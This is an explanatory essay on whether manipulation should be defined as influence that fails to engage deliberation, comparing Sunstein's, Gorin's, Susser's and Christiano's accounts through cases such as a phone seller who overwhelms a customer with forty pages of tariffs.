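# Manipulation and deliberation: whether manipulation means failing to engage reflective choice, and whether overloading it counts

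## What manipulation, persuasion and deliberation mean in this dispute

Manipulation, in the everyday sense, is a way of getting people to do something without forcing them and without simply giving them good reasons. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what sets it apart. Many of them explain the difference in terms of deliberation, which means consciously weighing the reasons for and against one's options before choosing. On their view, a manipulator bypasses a person's deliberation, impairs it, or doesn't engage it enough. But some influence appears to work by giving a person more to deliberate about than she can handle, and the influencer benefits from whatever she does once she gives up. Whether this is also manipulation depends on how the word is defined.

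*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, opens with an invented example. Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and reasoning with her has failed. Irving might now make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, threaten to sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these manipulation, though perhaps not everyone would accept every item. The details also matter, since making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if she was planning something seriously immoral.

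These are cases of ordinary manipulation. In debates about free will, the word usually means the far more drastic reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states by brainwashing, neural engineering or supernatural means. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, retells a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean hires psychologists to implant a tireless worker's mental states in an academic named Beth and remove whatever values held her back. The dispute about deliberation concerns manipulation like Irving's, and Beth's case is useful mainly as an extreme comparison.

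### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Rational persuasion means influencing people by offering reasons and evidence they can assess. A friend who lays two electricity bills side by side and points out that one supplier charges less is using rational persuasion. The friend wants to change what someone does, but that alone does not make the influence manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) observes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that nobody manipulates a driver by warning him that he is about to crash, or a debtor by reminding her that a bill is due.

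Coercion works by force, or by threats that leave the target no acceptable alternative. An employer who tells a worker to come in on Saturdays or lose her job is coercing her. She can still accept dismissal, just as someone who breaks a law can pay the fine or go to jail, a point Sunstein stresses in *Manipulation* (2025). He adds that coercion is usually blunt and open, which fits the fact that a threat works only if its target knows about it.

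To deceive people is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief. Lying is the obvious way to do this, but a true statement can also deceive. Sunstein gives the example of a seller who offers an airline ticket for "just $199" and leaves out the fees that bring the total to $299.

Sunstein offers a test case of everyday manipulation in which a father wants his grown child to visit him in a remote town. He reminds the child that he raised them and that it wasn't always fun, then asks, "who knows whether I'm going to live a lot longer?" Most people would probably call this a guilt trip. The father says nothing false and threatens nothing. He may even give a reason to visit, but his speech works mainly by making the child feel guilty.

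Manipulation has no sharp borders with persuasion, coercion or deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This is plainly not persuasion, and it falls short of coercion because refusing would have been awkward and difficult for the patient, but not overwhelmingly so. Some theorists treat deception as one variety of manipulation, and much manipulation does rely on false beliefs, but a child who nags for an ice cream manipulates without deceiving anyone.

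People also use "manipulation" for tactics that change someone's situation without changing how she thinks. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, illustrates this with a case by the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him away. He climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back as a suicide risk, and the officer now has to admit him. Noggle says that Smith manipulated the police psychologically, by changing what they believed, and the officer situationally, by making refusal unworkable. Arguments about deliberation mostly concern the psychological kind, which leaves the target's options as they were and influences how she chooses among them.

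### Deliberation and the two kinds of thinking

To deliberate at all, a person needs certain abilities. Gorin calls them the rational capacities and gives a list that he expects to be relatively uncontroversial. They are the abilities

- to assess and revise one's beliefs in accordance with basic logic;
- to evaluate one's options by criteria that come from one's own beliefs, values and preferences;
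- to adjust those beliefs, values and preferences in the light of new information;
- to act on one's judgement about what one has most reason to do.

These are the deliberative capacities, and they include more than thinking. Someone who correctly concludes that she should leave a party, and then stays because a friend has played on a compulsion of hers, has reasoned well but failed at the last item on the list. The list does not include time or effort. How much a person deliberates is separate from how well she does it, since she can deliberate badly for an hour or see in ten seconds which option serves her values.

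Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, reflective kind, and writers on manipulation have borrowed the division. Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, a chapter from his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, uses labels proposed by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 operates quickly, with little or no effort and no sense of voluntary control, as when we see at a glance that a woman in a photograph is angry. System 2 covers mental work that demands attention, such as multiplying 17 by 24, which most people have to do in steps while holding the intermediate results in memory. Filling out a tax form and comparing two washing machines for overall value are also System 2 work, and so is deliberation as defined above.

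The two kinds of thinking normally happen at the same time. Impressions and impulses arise automatically all the time, and people mostly act on them with little or no revision. Slow thinking takes over when a question has no automatic answer or when something surprising happens. It requires attention, which Kahneman describes as a limited budget, and people who try to exceed that budget fail at the task.

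In Sunstein's account, manipulators often target System 1 and try to bypass or undermine System 2. But the distinction between the two systems is too rough to treat an appeal to fast thinking as the mark of manipulation. Kahneman himself offers the two systems as shorthand and concedes that his colleagues dislike talk of little people inside the head. Many theories assume that certain responses can come only from slow deliberation, but De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews the evidence in several fields and finds no solid ground for that assumption. The features usually listed for each kind of thinking also don't always go together. Fast thinking is supposed to be unconscious, effortless and associative, and slow thinking conscious, effortful and rule-based, but *Dual Process Theory* points out that just six such pairs allow 64 combinations. According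 to *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, some researchers would fit both kinds of thinking into one theory with one set of rules.

In everyday life, answering at a glance is still different from working something out. But these points mean that "System 1" and "System 2" are best read as names for less and more effortful thinking, and that an argument about manipulation shouldn't depend on the mind having two separate faculties that a manipulator can choose between.

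### Two questions, and how to test an answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions about manipulation: which influences are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, divides the evaluation question into what is wrong with manipulation and when it might still be justified.

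A case in the encyclopedia entry shows why whether an act is manipulative and whether it is wrong are separate questions. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, uses one of his tactics to make her reveal where it is. He clearly seems to manipulate her, and he also seems right to do it. Anyone who defined manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful homicide, would have to deny one or the other. Sunstein rejects the view that "manipulative", like "cruel", always expresses a moral judgment, because a doctor might manipulate a patient to protect her health, and the act might be good. He prefers to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards. Most philosophers also leave wrongness out of the definition, though a common view among them is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection.

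A financial adviser who gives a client more paperwork than she can absorb may wrong her by failing in his duty to advise her, whether or not this counts as manipulation. Showing that overloading people is wrong therefore doesn't establish that it is manipulative, and excluding it from the definition of manipulation doesn't make it acceptable.

Philosophers test answers to the identification question against cases. A definition is too narrow if it excludes clear cases of manipulation, and too wide if it includes influences that clearly aren't manipulation. The proposal that manipulation is hidden influence fits subliminal advertising, but it looks too narrow because a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. The proposal that manipulation is every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion seems too wide, because it includes a job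 applicant who wears a good suit to an interview. He wears the suit to make an impression, and it is poor evidence of what he is like from day to day, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating the panel.

This way of testing depends on people's verdicts on the cases, which can differ. The encyclopedia entry allows that a well-supported theory might lead people to revise some of them. Sunstein wonders what is in dispute when people disagree about what manipulation means, and whether majority usage should settle it. A clear case such as subliminal advertising (if it worked as claimed) should therefore weigh heavily against a definition that leaves it out, but anyone who relies on a contested case also has to argue for their verdict on it.

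### The phone-plan example

A woman comes into a shop to choose between two phone plans. Plan A costs $20 a month and includes 10 gigabytes of data. Plan B costs $30 and includes 40. She uses about 6 gigabytes a month, so plan A would suit her better. The seller earns a commission on plan B and none on plan A. He has at least four ways of getting her to take B.

1. **An unnoticed cue.** He has the name of plan B flash up on a screen behind him, too briefly for her to see it. The powers of subliminal messages are almost certainly much exaggerated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions, but suppose that this one works. She chooses B, and her deliberative capacities play no part in the effect.
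2. **A misleading frame.** He tells her that data costs 75 cents a gigabyte on plan B and two dollars a gigabyte on plan A. Both figures are correct. They would be helpful to someone who used all 40 gigabytes, but she would be paying for 34 that she never touches.
3. **Good reasons, chosen because they work.** She has mentioned a holiday abroad, and plan B includes calls from other countries, so he tells her that. It is true, it is clear, and it is a genuine point in favour of B, though too small to make B the better plan for her. He picked it because he expected it to move her, and he would have picked a bad reason just as readily. Gorin argues that an influencer can manipulate someone even when good reasons are all she uses.
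4. **Forty pages and a recommendation.** He hands her forty accurate pages on the two plans, with tariffs, roaming rates, discount conditions and cancellation terms, and he recommends B. Everything she needs in order to see that A suits her is in there. She begins to compare, loses track somewhere in the roaming tables, and takes B.

The fourth method has two parts. The forty pages are an overload, which means the seller deliberately gives her more material than she can process in order to affect her choice. The recommendation is a steer, which settles the choice once her deliberation has failed. Each part would probably have less effect alone. She could see from one clear page that A was cheaper and large enough, whatever he recommended. If he gave her the forty pages but no recommendation, she might pick either plan or go home.

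He doesn't coerce her, since he makes no threat and she is free to leave. He doesn't have to deceive her either. If he told her that B was the best plan for her, he would be lying, and that would be enough to condemn him without any theory of manipulation. So suppose he says only that the shop recommends B, which is true. He could even tell her about the commission. That might make her wary, but it wouldn't help her find the right rows in the tables.

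The method looks much like rational persuasion, because the buyer gets accurate information about both options and as much time as she wants. It also differs from burying key terms in fine print, which Sunstein counts as manipulation in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*. Fine print helps the seller when the buyer fails to read it, but this buyer keeps reading for as long as she can.

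That makes the case awkward for anyone who, like Sunstein, defines manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The flashing name bypasses her deliberation, but the forty pages require far more of it than one clear page would, and the seller makes his sale because she can't manage that much.

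## Defining manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage deliberation

In the 2015 draft of *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein proposes that an effort to influence people's choices is manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" is the most important part of this definition, which Sunstein's 2016 article repeats almost word for word.

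### The definition word by word

The word "effort" limits manipulation to things people do on purpose. Cold weather and snow often change people's plans without prompting much reflection, and Sunstein grants that nature can in a sense manipulate people. He excludes such cases because ordinary usage seems to require intent. The effort must also be aimed at influencing a choice. A woman who takes a gloomy friend to lunch to cheer him up doesn't appeal to his reflective capacities, but she isn't manipulating him unless she is trying to influence a decision he makes.

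The phrase "to the extent that" in Sunstein's definition makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising tries to bypass deliberation altogether. Other influences, such as framing a problem in a certain way, only trigger an automatic response and leave a good deal of room for thought. Sunstein's mild example comes from the television series *Mad Men*, in which the advertising man Don Draper sells Kodak a campaign for its new slide projector by calling it a carousel and linking it to childhood and a lost past. On this view, two people who disagree about whether an advertisement is manipulation may agree about what it does and disagree only about how much of that is worth complaining about. Manipulation in Sunstein's sense occurs in markets, political campaigns, friendships and families. He would leave a lot of it alone, and thinks trying to get rid of it would be fussy, even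 a bit inhuman.

Sunstein considers the same definition without "sufficiently" and rejects it as far too broad. A good friend may present an option in its most attractive light and in a cheerful voice, a transport department may run a graphic campaign against texting while driving, and a politician may argue for same-sex marriage by movingly describing how same-sex couples live. People could debate whether any of this appeals to the capacity for reflective choice, but Sunstein says that even if it doesn't, it isn't necessarily manipulation. He adds "sufficiently" to convey that the influencer has tricked or fooled people in some sense, or at least hasn't adequately engaged their deliberative capacities. He also says that victims of manipulation can justly complain that they didn't have a fair chance to decide for themselves.

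He leaves "sufficiently" open on purpose, because how much deliberation is enough depends on the question at hand. A sign that warns of deer on a remote road is clearly not manipulative, while a vivid presentation of the advantages of a particular mortgage is a borderline case.

The standard is objective, so it depends on whether the influencer has in fact engaged the chooser's capacities sufficiently, whatever the chooser believes. Sunstein observes that victims of manipulation often feel betrayed once they learn the full story, but on an objective standard that feeling is at most evidence of manipulation. A customer who ignored a clear page of terms may feel betrayed without having been manipulated. Sunstein also insists that a salesman can manipulate a customer into buying a car even if she is delighted with it.

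### Two ways of framing a risk

Sunstein tests the definition on a case in which public officials want people to adopt a healthy habit. They announce that anyone who doesn't will triple their risk of dying from heart disease. For the people they address, the risk is 1 in 100,000 with the habit and 3 in 100,000 without it. Among a million people, that would mean 30 deaths instead of 10. "Triple" is accurate, but it is much more alarming than "two more in 100,000". Sunstein thinks it reasonable to see the choice of words as an effort to frighten people, and so as manipulation in at least a mild sense. It might still be justified if it saved many lives.

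The officials could reply that every description of a risk has to frame it somehow. Sunstein answers that framing in general isn't manipulation, but choosing this frame can be. Noggle supports the point with an analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into one another. If Jones takes advantage of this to bump a job rival out the door just as it closes, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

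The analogy also counts against one of Sunstein's claims about defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. He argues that life is impossible without default rules, so an official who picks one and hides nothing is not manipulating anyone. But the need for some default does not excuse every choice of default, just as a crowded train does not excuse Jones. Sunstein's better argument, in the same passage, is that people opt out of defaults they dislike when opting out is easy.

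Sunstein's second framing case relies on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Officials who want households to save energy might tell them how much they will lose by doing nothing instead of how much they will gain by acting. He finds this harder to judge but leans towards saying it isn't manipulative, because people remain fully capable of assessing the overall effects.

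He doesn't explain why he judges the two frames differently. One plausible explanation is that a householder who hears that she will lose $200 a year has all the information she needs to restate it as a saving of $200. Someone who hears that a risk will triple can't work out how large it is, because the officials have left out the starting figure. If that is the reason, his test is whether the message omits something the target needs. This is more precise than asking whether the message "sufficiently engages" her, and it is also a different test, since a message can omit nothing and still be hard to think about.

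Sunstein is harsher on the banks that, after a new Federal Reserve rule, urged customers to sign up for costly overdraft programmes with slogans such as "Stay protected". He thinks customers could reasonably claim that the banks were manipulating them, and to their detriment. Since the energy campaign also used loss aversion, he distinguishes the banks by their self-interest and the surrounding context. But the definition doesn't mention motives. If the banks' customers could assess the overall effects as well as the householders could, both campaigns should get the same verdict. Self-interest fits better among the factors that make manipulation more objectionable, where Sunstein puts it elsewhere in the article.

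### Choices that need no deliberation

Sunstein concedes in a footnote that some judgements people properly make automatically, such as immediate attractions to certain foods or persons, complicate his definition. Suppose a man wants his flatmate to stop buying oysters. Arguing with her about the price would not be manipulative, but repeatedly comparing oysters to something revolting until she can't face them does look manipulative. Yet a taste for oysters never called for deliberation, so it is hard to see how he has engaged too little of it.

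Sunstein credits the philosopher Anne Barnhill with raising the problem. He accepts that his definition may not cover every kind of manipulation, but sets the matter aside as beyond his focus. He evidently kept thinking about it, because the index to his 2025 book lists three pages on "properly nondeliberative decisions".

The concession is more serious than its place in a footnote suggests, because defining manipulation as influence that engages too little deliberation excludes any manipulation that occurs when no deliberation is called for.

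### Older formulas

Several earlier writers had a similar idea. Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that manipulation doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals". Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, writing about informed consent in the same year, defined psychological manipulation as an intentional act that successfully influences people by changing mental processes "other than those involved in understanding". T. M. Wilkinson wrote that manipulation "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities" and treats people as "tools and fools". Sunstein, who quotes all of them, remarks that an idea like perverting a choice itself needs to be defined.

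He suggests that Raz's verb could refer to methods that don't appeal to, or produce, "the right degree or kind" of reflective deliberation. This is broader than his own definition, where he explains that "sufficiently" applies to the degree of deliberation. A method that produced a lot of deliberation of the wrong kind would count as manipulation on this reading of Raz, but might not under his own definition.

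Faden and Beauchamp's formula is broad in another way. A doctor might deliberately use a calm voice to settle a patient's nerves enough for her to agree to an operation. This changes her mood but not her understanding, so the formula seems to count it as manipulation, and there is no qualifier like "sufficiently" that could exclude it.

Faden and Beauchamp, like Wilkinson, also require the influence to succeed, while Sunstein's definition includes efforts that fail. If the phone seller flashes the name of plan B while his customer is looking in her bag, his act is manipulative on Sunstein's definition even though it has no effect. On the other two definitions, he has only tried to manipulate her. This difference matters little to the dispute about deliberation, and we can say "attempted manipulation" where it does matter.

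### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as covert influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Unlike Sunstein, they base their definition on the target's awareness rather than her deliberation. On their account, someone can influence a person irrationally without manipulating her, and can manipulate her even when she decides rationally.

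Susser and colleagues argue for this with two cases about a man who loves martinis but agrees that he shouldn't drink. In the first, his friends parade excellent martinis in front of him until he gives in. He knows what they are doing and can take it into account, so the choice is still his own, and they have not manipulated him. In the second, other friends know that he worries about his weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, without telling him why, and he decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues say that these friends have manipulated him, even though he makes what he himself regards as the better decision.

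By contrast, the articles would probably not be manipulative under Sunstein's definition. If they are accurate, they give the man relevant information, and he thinks about it. The same disagreement arises over a real case. The state of Minnesota told its citizens that 90 per cent of Minnesotans pay their taxes, hoping that the rest would follow. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden. Sunstein says that accusing a truthful official of manipulation for this type of message would strain the concept, since information about what other people do can be part of reflective deliberation.

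The usual objection to the covert-influence account is that a lot of manipulation is open. Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard not to notice. Some theorists have replied that the manipulator hides his intention even when he doesn't hide the influence. That describes Iago, but not a nagging teenager or friends who openly pressure someone to smoke.

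Susser and colleagues respond by denying that open guilt trips and temptations are manipulation at all. On their view, an influence the target can't resist is coercion, and a target who can resist but doesn't has simply acted on bad reasons. This is consistent but not very convincing. The father who wants his grown child to visit may be quite easy to resist. Saying that he merely offers a bad reason leaves out what people object to, which is that he uses guilt to get a visit he couldn't get by argument. The reply also commits Susser and colleagues to some odd verdicts in their own field. The ride-hailing company Uber sent drivers who were trying to log off messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" Susser and colleagues say that the messages exploit people's preoccupation with goals but aren't manipulative, because nothing about them is hidden.

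Hiddenness is also hard to define. According to Susser and colleagues, Sunstein rejects it as the defining feature of manipulation because it is unclear what an influencer would have to reveal. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets surely needn't also print an explanation of the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues answer that an influence is hidden when it defeats assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers can easily guess that the health authorities want to put them off smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures so that people would drink instead, the influence would have been hidden. This is a good answer to Sunstein's question, but it doesn't resolve the cases of the father and the teenager.

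### Too narrow or too broad

Noggle raises a more general difficulty for anyone who defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypass" means that deliberation plays no part, the definition fits subliminal messages and hypnosis, assuming they work as advertised, and almost nothing else. It doesn't fit any of the tactics Irving might try on Tonya, because none of them completely prevents her from deliberating.

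If "bypass" covers every non-rational influence on deliberation, the definition is far too broad. It includes graphic smoking warnings that tell people nothing new and wearing a good suit to a job interview. It also includes the appeal to the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end of what they are about to do.

Noggle considers two replies and finds that neither solves the problem. The first is to call the suit harmless manipulation, but then someone has to explain what separates the harmless kind from the wrongful kind. The second is to count appeals to emotion as rational. That leaves the question of which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to what the definition was supposed to settle.

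Sunstein adds "sufficiently" to set a standard between these extremes. The applicant's case tests whether the word helps. Hiring someone calls for careful thought, and the suit, judged on its own, does nothing to encourage any. Sunstein discusses a job-seeker who studies social influence to make employers like him, and sees nothing wrong with this unless the tricks are egregious, because everyone understands such dealings as instrumental. That is a reason to tolerate the influence, but it doesn't settle whether the influence engages enough deliberation to fall outside the definition.

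Sunstein's definition misclassifies a case whether "sufficiently" applies to each influence separately or to the whole decision. If it applies to each influence, the applicant's suit counts as manipulation. A defender of Sunstein could apply it to the whole decision instead, since the panel also reads a CV, asks questions and discusses the candidates, and so deliberates enough overall. But then a financial adviser would not count as manipulating a client if he carefully went through her pension options with her for two hours and, at some point, flashed the name of one fund on a screen too briefly for her to notice. He has still manipulated her, even though she has deliberated plenty.

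The difference is probably that the panel can make allowances for a suit, while nobody can make allowances for something she can't see. But that explains the difference by what the target is aware of, not by how much she deliberates. People who already know which cases are manipulative can use "sufficiently" to describe the result, but the word gives little help to someone trying to decide unclear cases.

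Susser and colleagues make a related criticism. They say that how much an influencer ought to engage someone's capacities is a question about values, and that this clashes with Sunstein's view that manipulation is sometimes justified. Suppose the police trick a kidnapper to free his victim. If the trick was justified, then they engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as they should have. That engagement was therefore sufficient, so the definition doesn't count the trick as manipulation.

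Sunstein had already answered this in a footnote to the 2015 draft, where he writes that "sufficiently" concerns how much reflection is involved and not whether the influencer was justified. His answer is sound but incomplete. A decision can call for a certain amount of thought even when someone has an excellent reason to prevent it, as with the kidnapper's decision to reveal an address. But Susser and colleagues are still right that the word depends on a standard for how much thought a choice deserves, and Sunstein doesn't supply one.

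Marketing researchers had the same difficulty when they commented on his article. Gatignon and Le Nagard (2016), in *Manipulating Consumers is not Marketing*, wanted a narrower definition that nobody could confuse with social influence in general. Alba and Zheng (2016), in *> 50 Shades*, said that philosophical and definitional complications made it hard for them to produce actionable policy recommendations.

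### Honest bad reasoning

In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano gives a counterexample that doesn't depend on where the threshold for sufficient engagement lies. People often reason badly without noticing, and sometimes persuade others with the same bad reasoning. In a sense, such a speaker doesn't sufficiently engage the listener's rational abilities. But he doesn't realize this, and Christiano doesn't think he manipulates anyone.

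The phone shop shows how strong the objection is. One seller knows that plan A would suit his customer better, but he tells her that plan B is cheaper per gigabyte, expecting the figure to mislead her. A colleague who has never thought about unused data believes that only the price per gigabyte matters, and he gives another customer the same advice. Both customers hear the same words, do the same amount of thinking and buy the wrong plan. Sunstein's standard is objective, so it implies that both sellers have engaged their customers' deliberation to the same extent, yet only the seller who knows that plan A is better seems to be a manipulator.

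Sunstein could appeal to his requirement of intention, but it isn't clear how much he requires. If the influencer only has to intend to affect the choice, the honest seller meets the requirement, because he is trying to sell plan B. He doesn't meet it if the influencer has to intend to keep the customer from thinking properly. But then much of the difference between manipulation and persuasion depends on the influencer's intention, which isn't part of what "sufficiently engage" means. Under this stricter reading, someone who guilt-trips people out of habit, without intending to cloud their thinking, also wouldn't count as manipulating them.

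Another possible reply is that bad arguments do engage deliberation, since the listener considers them and finds them convincing. This reply would clear both sellers of manipulation, including the one who set out to mislead.

Christiano doubts that anyone will find conditions that fit every case of manipulation, so he offers only a sufficient one for wrongful manipulation, which he calls the "knowing use of flawed reasoning". It has three parts:

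- A influences B by means of a flawed process of reasoning.
- A knows that this works because B is unaware of the flaw or unable to correct it.
- Without the flaw, B would go in a different direction, against A's purpose.

The flaw might be a false premise, a hasty inference such as guilt by association, or fear or pride that gets in the way of B's thinking. Under this condition, the seller who knows better is manipulating B and his honest colleague is not, because the condition depends on what the seller knows and wants. It sets no minimum amount of deliberation.

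### From "engage" to "respect"

*Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025), words the definition differently, describing manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Sunstein no longer presents this as the only definition. He says that manipulation comes in many varieties, and that trickery and covert influence also fail to respect this capacity.

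Sunstein demonstrated the idea in an interview, the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He said he had worked on the book for 15 years, and that if people didn't like it he would be so dispirited that he didn't know how he would cope, with two children and two dogs. He then said that he had just manipulated his audience, because anyone who talks like that isn't respecting other people's capacity to make their own choices. The example fits a definition of manipulation in terms of respect but not the covert-influence account, since he did it entirely in the open.

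Replacing "engage" with "respect" shifts the definition from what happens in the target's mind to how the influencer treats her. This helps with Christiano's counterexample, because a seller who passes on his own honest mistake doesn't treat his customer with disrespect. It may also help with the oyster case, because the flatmate might reasonably feel that the man was working on her instead of talking to her, even though the matter called for no deliberation. An influencer can also fail to respect someone's capacity to deliberate while keeping it extremely busy, so a large amount of deliberation no longer automatically rules out manipulation.

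Adding "respect" to the definition creates a problem, however, because it makes the claim that manipulation is disrespectful true more or less by definition. In the 2015 draft, Sunstein argued that manipulation is wrong partly because it fails to treat people with respect. The book's next chapter, *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein 2025), still gives that explanation on Kantian grounds, which concern people's dignity and their authority over their own choices. Sunstein acknowledges in the book that his preferred definitions "embed something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong". He can still define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, as he plans to, since a presumption can be outweighed. But people who disagree about whether an influence is wrong will now often disagree about whether it is disrespectful, and so about whether it is manipulation.

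"Respect" is also no more precise than "sufficiently". Few people would say that the applicant in the good suit disrespects the panel, but the definition doesn't explain why not. To apply the definition to a disputed case, someone would have to say what counts as mistreating a person's capacity for deliberation. An obvious candidate is making that capacity work worse.

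## Defining manipulation as influence that impairs reasoning

Many philosophers think that a manipulator must either bypass someone's deliberative capacities or subvert them, which means making them work worse or exploiting a flaw in them. On this view, appealing too little to someone's deliberation is not enough for manipulation. Gorin calls this the Bypass or Subvert View. He thinks it is the dominant view of manipulation among philosophers, if there is one, and that it is false.

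Gorin traces the view's appeal to two sources. Many manipulators do bypass or subvert people's capacities. People also use "manipulation" as a term of criticism and regard rational persuasion as harmless or even admirable, so they assume that nobody can manipulate and rationally persuade at the same time. Gorin tests four readings of the view, moving to a more generous one whenever he finds a manipulator whom the current reading leaves out.

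### Bypassing and active interference

On the strictest reading, an influence is manipulative only if it doesn't engage the target's capacities at all. Gorin's counterexample, Election, concerns Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true, but he regularly quotes Scripture in public so that these voters will think he is like them. If they vote for him largely because of this, he has plausibly manipulated them. But his plan depends on their reasoning, since it works only if they infer from the quotations that he shares their outlook and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

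A defender of the view can concede this and say that Jones subverts the voters' capacities instead. Gorin first takes subversion to mean active interference, in which the manipulator produces psychological states that stop someone's capacities from working properly. Two of his cases fit this reading. In Theater, a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a friend. On the way he stirs up her compulsion to check the stove, and she turns back, as he intended. She can no longer act on her decision to see the play. In Legislation, officials want to pass a bill that will increase their power. They frighten the public through a compliant press and then present the bill as a security measure. The frightened citizens give too much weight to anything that promises safety, so they judge the bill badly.

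In Futile Treatment, by contrast, the manipulator exploits a bias that is already there, rather than interfering by putting compulsion or panic into someone's mind. Ms Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, because someone younger or healthier would benefit more, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients who receive the treatment do not survive, instead of telling her that 90 per cent do. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it, though it was never on offer, and she keeps her good opinion of him.

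This verdict depends on how the framing works. If the words "do not survive" frightened Ms Jackson so badly that she couldn't think, the doctor would be interfering much as the officials do. Gorin assumes the words don't have that effect. The case also differs from the health campaign that announces a tripled risk without giving the starting figure, because Ms Jackson can subtract 10 from 100. The doctor still seems to manipulate her, even though he has given her all the information she needs.

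### What the capacities are for

To cover the doctor's case, Gorin shifts his focus from how a manipulator interferes with rational capacities to what those capacities are for. On the narrow-purpose reading, someone subverts a person's rational capacities if he changes her behaviour through a process that keeps them from serving their purpose, which is to help her achieve her own ends, given her existing beliefs and values. Ms Jackson's end in medical matters is to improve her health and live as long as possible. By her own standards she should have kept demanding the treatment, but the doctor's choice of words stopped her, and on this reading it doesn't matter that he didn't create the bias.

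In the milder of Gorin's two counterexamples, a severely depressed patient can't bring herself to make a decision that fits her own considered judgement, so her doctor frames the options in a way that gets her to make it. The depression was keeping her capacities from working, and the framing compensates for that. Gorin holds that the doctor manipulates her patient, and that in this case the manipulation isn't even presumptively wrong. He suspects that people who would deny that it's manipulation do so because they think manipulation is always wrong.

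His stronger counterexample is Lucrative Suicide. Jacques has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James stands to inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending him to accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks them over, is convinced, and kills himself. He reasons calmly, and his conclusion follows from what he believes and values. James hasn't frightened him or exploited a bias.

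One could answer that Jacques's suicide was unreasonable even if it was consistent with his beliefs, perhaps because he was wrong to think that life without God is meaningless or that suicide is the right response. This leads to the wide-purpose reading, on which the rational capacities are meant to guide a person towards what she has reason to do, whether or not she recognises those reasons. Claudia Mills held a view of this kind, on which a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound ones. Gorin points out that this doesn't quite fit James, who never claims that God's non-existence is a reason for suicide, which Jacques already believes. So Gorin amends her account to include a manipulator who exploits a mistake his target has already made.

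Mills also wrote that a manipulator cares whether a reason works, not whether it is good, since a bad reason can work "as well as, or better than, a good one". Gorin replies that good reasons can also work as well as bad ones, or better. Someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best, and then he isn't passing off anything bad as good.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

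Gorin gives two examples of this. In Trust Me, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. He doubts she will believe it, so he sets out to earn her trust. He gives her sensible advice, offers her sound arguments, makes true claims she can easily check, and criticises other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. According to Gorin, he was manipulating her each time he gave her a sound argument. If she read his journal a year later, she could reasonably conclude as much.

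In Gorin's example Global Warming, a candidate named Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on this. She learns from polling experts which issues matter most to voters, adopts the popular position on everything except emissions, argues for those positions persuasively, and wins. Most of the people who voted for her oppose her environmental policies, which she then aggressively puts into effect. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. Her voters therefore did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons, but he thinks she still acted manipulatively.

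He concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. If he is right, none of the readings of "bypass or subvert" he considers covers all manipulation, and the same act can be both rational persuasion and manipulation.

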